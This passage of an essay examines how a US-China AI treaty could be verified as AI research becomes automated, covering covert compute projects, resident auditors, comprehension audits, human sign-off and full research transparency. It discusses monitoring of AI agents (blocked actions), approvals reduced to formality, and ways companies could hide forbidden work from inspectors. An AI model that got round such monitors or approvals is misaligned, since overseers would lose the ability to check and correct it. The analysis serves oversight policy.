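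Someone also has to sign off on the budget. At the draft's 2025 price, 10,000 H100s would cost more than $300 million, and the official who approved the payment would know the supplier and perhaps the delivery address, though not necessarily what the chips were for. American law already requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Software is unlikely to replace the person who signs off completely as long as governments want someone to hold responsible. In a covert state project, the money might come from a secret military budget, and inspectors would have little chance of finding the official who approved it.

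Security staff know who enters a building, which rooms are closed to most employees and which networks have no outside connection. Inspectors could easily find these staff at a declared site, but a state would choose discreet guards for a covert one, so entry records might be more useful than the guards' testimony. AI systems can watch cameras and network traffic, which would reduce the number of guards, but people would probably still vet the staff and deal with intruders.

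Technicians who install and repair chips know how many there are and how they are connected. The draft notes that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. A technician who fitted fast connections would therefore know that a site was equipped for training, even without knowing what was trained there. Inspectors could look for these technicians through equipment suppliers and maintenance contracts. Automating research does not automate physical repairs, but a project in a hurry might go without repairs. If 10% of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 73% of the original chips would still work after three years.

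Builders and electricians know a site's address, cooling and power supply. They often work for ordinary contractors, so inspectors could trace them through building permits and electricity companies. Many would leave before the computers arrived and could not say what the site was for. Research agents would not replace these workers. A large new data centre would still need hundreds of them, but a project with 16 chips in an existing office might need none.

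### Auditors inside the laboratories

An inspector who works at a laboratory every day could get to know these people before anything goes wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and now has two at each. They watch daily operations and check that the operator follows the rules.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that governments consider a similar measure, requiring certain companies to accept independent auditors or supervisors. The paper's 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Besides nuclear inspectors, they point to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks. They worry that people who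 take less part in research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems.

Some companies have volunteered for outside scrutiny. Anthropic says the outside evaluators it plans to host will verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as Claude's share of research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also committed to embedding auditors. But a company that invites auditors can also limit what they see. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with five AI companies, and says those companies also provide it with access and tokens (the units in which companies measure model use).

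*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives an insider's account of the limits of METR's earlier work. The evaluators sent companies a questionnaire, and each question needed an obvious connection to the risk that a model would act against its developers' wishes, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. Evaluators working this way are unlikely to discover a problem they had not already thought of, whereas a resident auditor could follow up a chance remark at lunch.

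The draft treaty's auditors would come from the United States and China. A Chinese auditor who understood OpenAI's methods well enough to recognise a forbidden one could also take the permitted ones back to China. OpenAI would therefore want to restrict what the auditor saw, but each restriction would make a violation easier to hide. Nuclear inspectors at American plants do not face this problem because they work for the government that regulates the plants.

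At OpenAI's October ratio, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers would have 5,700 agent-workdays of activity every working day, which is more than auditors could read. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors instead select important pieces of work, such as a change to a training method, and question the people responsible. The session might last up to 90 minutes, and staff could use AI to find files but not to analyse them or compose answers. For each important part, at least one person would have to explain how it was designed, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody understood it.

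Such audits would help a treaty verifier by making companies keep people who can explain their methods. Companies currently have little incentive to do so. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well.

The audits would be much worse at finding a single forbidden piece of work than at detecting that staff could not explain much of what a laboratory did. If staff could not explain 25% of the laboratory's work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one unexplained piece. But if one of its 500 pieces of work was forbidden, 17 random audits would have a 3.4% chance of selecting it. Auditors would have to choose suspicious work instead, and the laboratory might leave the forbidden piece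 out of the records they chose from.

### Requiring a person's approval

A treaty could also create witnesses by requiring human approval. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only if people explicitly approve and help. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

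One version would require a named person to sign before a company started a large training run, used a new model internally or released it. Inspectors would know whom to question about each decision, and the signer could not easily deny having known about it. Responsibility may also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly.

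The treaty would have to select a small number of decisions for people to review. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August 2026. At one second each, approving a billion decisions would take about 139 people a year of full-time work. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000, or roughly 700 a day. About seven full-time staff could review those at five minutes each.

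Approval of a few large decisions could still become a formality. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research produces too much information too fast for people to oversee. A manager asked to approve a training run might have only an AI system's summary of experiments that other AI systems designed and ran. If the manager approves 100 such proposals in a row, an inspector cannot tell whether all 100 were good or the manager signs whatever arrives. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and note that even the scale behind Anthropic's 26% figure requires people to approve work but not to understand it.

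Inspectors could test approvers by slipping in proposals with deliberate errors. Someone who catches half of such errors has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row, so an approver who missed all five would probably not be checking much. A company could prepare for this by choosing approvers who were good at spotting errors but knew little else about the project, so they would pass the test but still be poor witnesses.

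Approval rules would also miss research that never involves a decision requiring approval. For example, a rule for large training runs would not cover an experiment on eight chips. If the treaty required a signature for every experiment, approvers would again be signing things they had no time to read.

### Letting rivals read the research

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, relies much less on interviews and signatures to monitor legal research. Each side would see the other's research directly and could object to anything it found dangerous. As Cotra describes it, everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, such as training code or experimental results. Anyone could also run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected, and researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

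Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Outside scientists would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter. A vague rule might be enough, because thousands of researchers at competing companies would in effect become inspectors, with both the expertise and the motive to object if somebody broke the rule's spirit.

They would face the same large volume of AI-written code as resident auditors, but each government could use its own AI system to read it. This would avoid one of the main difficulties with automated code review inside a closed laboratory, where each side has to trust a reviewer that the other helped to build.

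Cotra nevertheless calls total transparency "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. This is METR's line of work, so she has a professional interest in it, but she also says anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems can be trusted.

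Full transparency would also conflict with Scher and MIRI's approach. Their treaty forbids states from publishing prohibited research, and one of Scher's 28 mechanisms is to keep existing algorithms and training data secret so that covert projects cannot use them. Plan A would make new methods public and rely on legal projects' greater computing power to keep them ahead of covert ones. Before agreeing to publish those methods, governments would therefore need to estimate how many chips a rival could hide.
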